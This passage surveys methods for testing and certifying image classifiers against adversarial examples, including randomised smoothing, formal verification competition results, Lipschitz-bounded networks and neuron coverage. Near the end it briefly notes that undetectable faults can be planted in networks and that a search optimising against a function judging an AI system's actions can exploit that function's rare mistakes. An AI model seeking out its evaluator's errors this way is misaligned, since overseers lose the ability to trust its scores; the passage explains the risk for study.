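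Sutton and colleagues also found a case in which random noise does reveal a classifier's fragility. Two classes fill the two halves of a ball, with no gap between them. When the number of dimensions, n, is large, a typical point is about 1/√n from the flat face where the classes meet. The distance a random step moves towards that face also shrinks as 1/√n, so noise keeps causing errors however large n is. If a gap of fixed width separates the classes, only the random step's movement shrinks, so noise causes almost no errors when n is large. A small gap between the classes is therefore enough to make a fragile classifier look stable under random noise.

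### Searching for rare errors

Gradient attacks need far less computation than random sampling to find errors. Twenty steps of PGD, with one gradient calculation each, routinely find errors that billions of random samples would miss. However, a failed attack doesn't prove that there are no errors.

Rare-event estimation is meant to measure tiny error rates without waiting for errors to turn up by chance. One common method might start with 1,000 noisy copies of an input and keep the 100 in which the correct class has the smallest lead. It duplicates these, moves each one at random in a way that preserves the noise distribution, and repeats the selection with a stricter cut-off. Each round reaches events ten times rarer, so 23 rounds are enough for a probability of 10^−23. With 100 moves per copy in each round, this takes about 2.3 million evaluations, while simple random sampling would take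 more than 10^23.

The estimated error rate can be far too low. If the correct class still leads by a wide margin a short distance from a thin region of error, nothing guides the selection towards that region. Even an exact error rate would not determine the distance to the nearest error, as the thin layer shows.

### Guarantees for a noise-averaged classifier

Randomised smoothing turns noise into a guarantee by changing the classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier as the one that gives each image the class that the original network most often assigns to its noisy copies. The guarantee applies if a share p of more than one half of the copies gets the same class. Moving the image by an ℓ2 distance r then lowers that share at most to

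Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

since a flat boundary is again the worst case. The share stays above one half, and the vote doesn't change, as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Ford and colleagues derived the same expression, with 1 − μ in place of p. It gives the largest possible median distance from the noisy copies to an error of the original network. It also gives a distance from the image within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change, though the original network may still have an error right beside the image.

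The vote needs only a reliable estimate of p, so it doesn't have to find any adversarial examples. Sutton and colleagues criticise noise-based methods because finding a single error with noise can take exponentially many samples. That is a good objection to using noise to detect adversarial examples, but it doesn't apply to the vote. Estimating p still takes many samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which guarantees a distance of 3.8σ. Using 10 million copies raises this only to 4.8σ. Larger distances mainly require more noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise.

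Researchers therefore often remove the noise before classifying each copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) did this at noise levels from 1 to 2, using a denoising model and an ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary images. It ran certification on only 250 images, so its percentages have a sampling uncertainty of up to about 6 points. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), randomised smoothing performs well at small radii, but its performance drops sharply as the radius grows, and denoising slows the drop.

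Other kinds of noise give guarantees in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods by certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right with a guarantee at a given radius. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier method in the comparison fell from 69.8% at a radius of 0.5 to 29.2% at a radius of 3. The new method scored 86.1% and 81.0% at the same radii and is nearly ten times as fast. However, it replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation, so its certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is. The radii are also small. An ℓ1 change of 3 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each pixel value by a quarter of a brightness step.

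### Proofs about the original network

Formal verification leaves the network as it is and tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. A typical verifier replaces each pixel value with the range the budget allows and calculates, layer by layer, the range each unit could produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the proof may have failed only because the calculated ranges are too wide. The verifier then picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and repeats the calculation for each case separately. Splitting k such units can produce up to 2^k cases.

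Brau and colleagues point out that complete verification, which always ends in a proof or a counterexample, is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) show the practical effect in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives results for six convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

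| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
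| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a budget of 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it could be more robust. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wide network's undecided cases alone took more than 16 days of computing time. At 8/255, the best proven robust accuracy is less than half the 73.71% that the record-holding network achieves under attack.

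The competition's largest network had 138 million parameters and took full-size ImageNet pictures, but some of its tasks allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and were about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, and their perturbation budget was 1/255.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The winning program settled 3,164 tasks in the main track, with one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-place program had 94 such results. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so answers very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Some tasks contain hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, to catch verifiers that wrongly report those networks as safe.

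Proofs can cover much more when a network has few inputs. One set of tasks uses networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units to generate collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. Dividing five dimensions as finely as the CIFAR-10 cube gives only about a million cells. Another set, for control systems with two to six dimensions, requires a proof that covers every state within the system's limits.

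Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit avoid the search because their guarantee follows from the gap between the top two scores. They can certify each new image as it arrives, without a test set. Hu and colleagues used a network of two billion parameters to certify 41.2% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. The network was 57.0% accurate on unaltered images. A version trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4% and was 41.0% accurate. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network was 92.7% accurate, with certified accuracies of 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42.

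Brau and colleagues note that a certificate shows an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. One reason is that standard attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine different parts of its input, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The results for language models are modest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would predict the same next token after perturbations of radius 0.002 to the numbers that represent its input. It certified 40% of 50 samples. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A lower factor had certified 54%, but some of those certificates were false. The paper's checks found no false certificates with the higher factor, but zero failures in 50 samples is still consistent with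 a failure rate of up to about 6%.

### Counting which units the tests activate

Software testers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to networks by measuring the share of hidden units that at least one test image activates above some threshold. If coverage is low, the tests haven't shown how the network behaves when many of its units are active.

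High coverage is much weaker evidence about adversarial examples. A linear classifier has no hidden units to cover but can still be easy to fool. In a deeper network, a perturbation can move an input across the decision boundary without switching any hidden unit on or off. Stricter criteria count combinations of active units, but 300 ReLUs can have up to 2^300 combinations (about 10^90), which is again too many to test.

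Coverage also depends on how the network is written. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its units can switch on or off within the budget. The two versions have the same adversarial examples, yet the same tests can give them different coverage. Coverage can help testers find neglected parts of a network, but it doesn't measure how far away the errors are.

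None of these methods can rule out deliberate sabotage in general, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that it is possible to plant faults that no efficient test can detect.

### When the untested inputs matter

Nearly all of the 10^3,699 cells contain only static. The work on perceptual manifolds found that networks give confident answers there too, but hardly anyone will ever submit such a picture. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, raises the question of why failures on constructed inputs should matter if a classifier works on the natural images it will receive. If future inputs come from the same source as the test images, the error rate on those images is the right measure, and the number of empty cells is irrelevant.

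An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the input. The relevant pictures are then the roughly 10^3,780 versions of each photograph within the budget, and these look like photographs, not static. The essay notes that many real applications must handle inputs from untrusted people.

The assumption can also fail without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that had been trained on noisy images. It classified 57% of heavily noisy images correctly, but only 10% of the publicly released versions, which differed only through JPEG compression that people can hardly see. Adversarial training doesn't reliably help with such shifts. When Ford and colleagues severely changed the contrast of CIFAR-10 images, an adversarially trained network was 55% accurate and an ordinary one 85%.

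Optimisation against a model causes a similar problem. The essay's example is a function that judges whether an AI system's proposed action looks good. The function may be right about almost every natural case and still be unsafe when a huge search optimises against it, because the search favours whatever scores highest, including the function's mistakes. If the function has passed 10,000 tests without an error, its error rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, if a system generates 10,000 new candidates from the same source, there is a 95% chance that the function misjudges at least one. If that mistake makes a bad candidate score higher than all the good ones, the system will choose it. A search that follows the function's gradient can find such a candidate in far fewer attempts.
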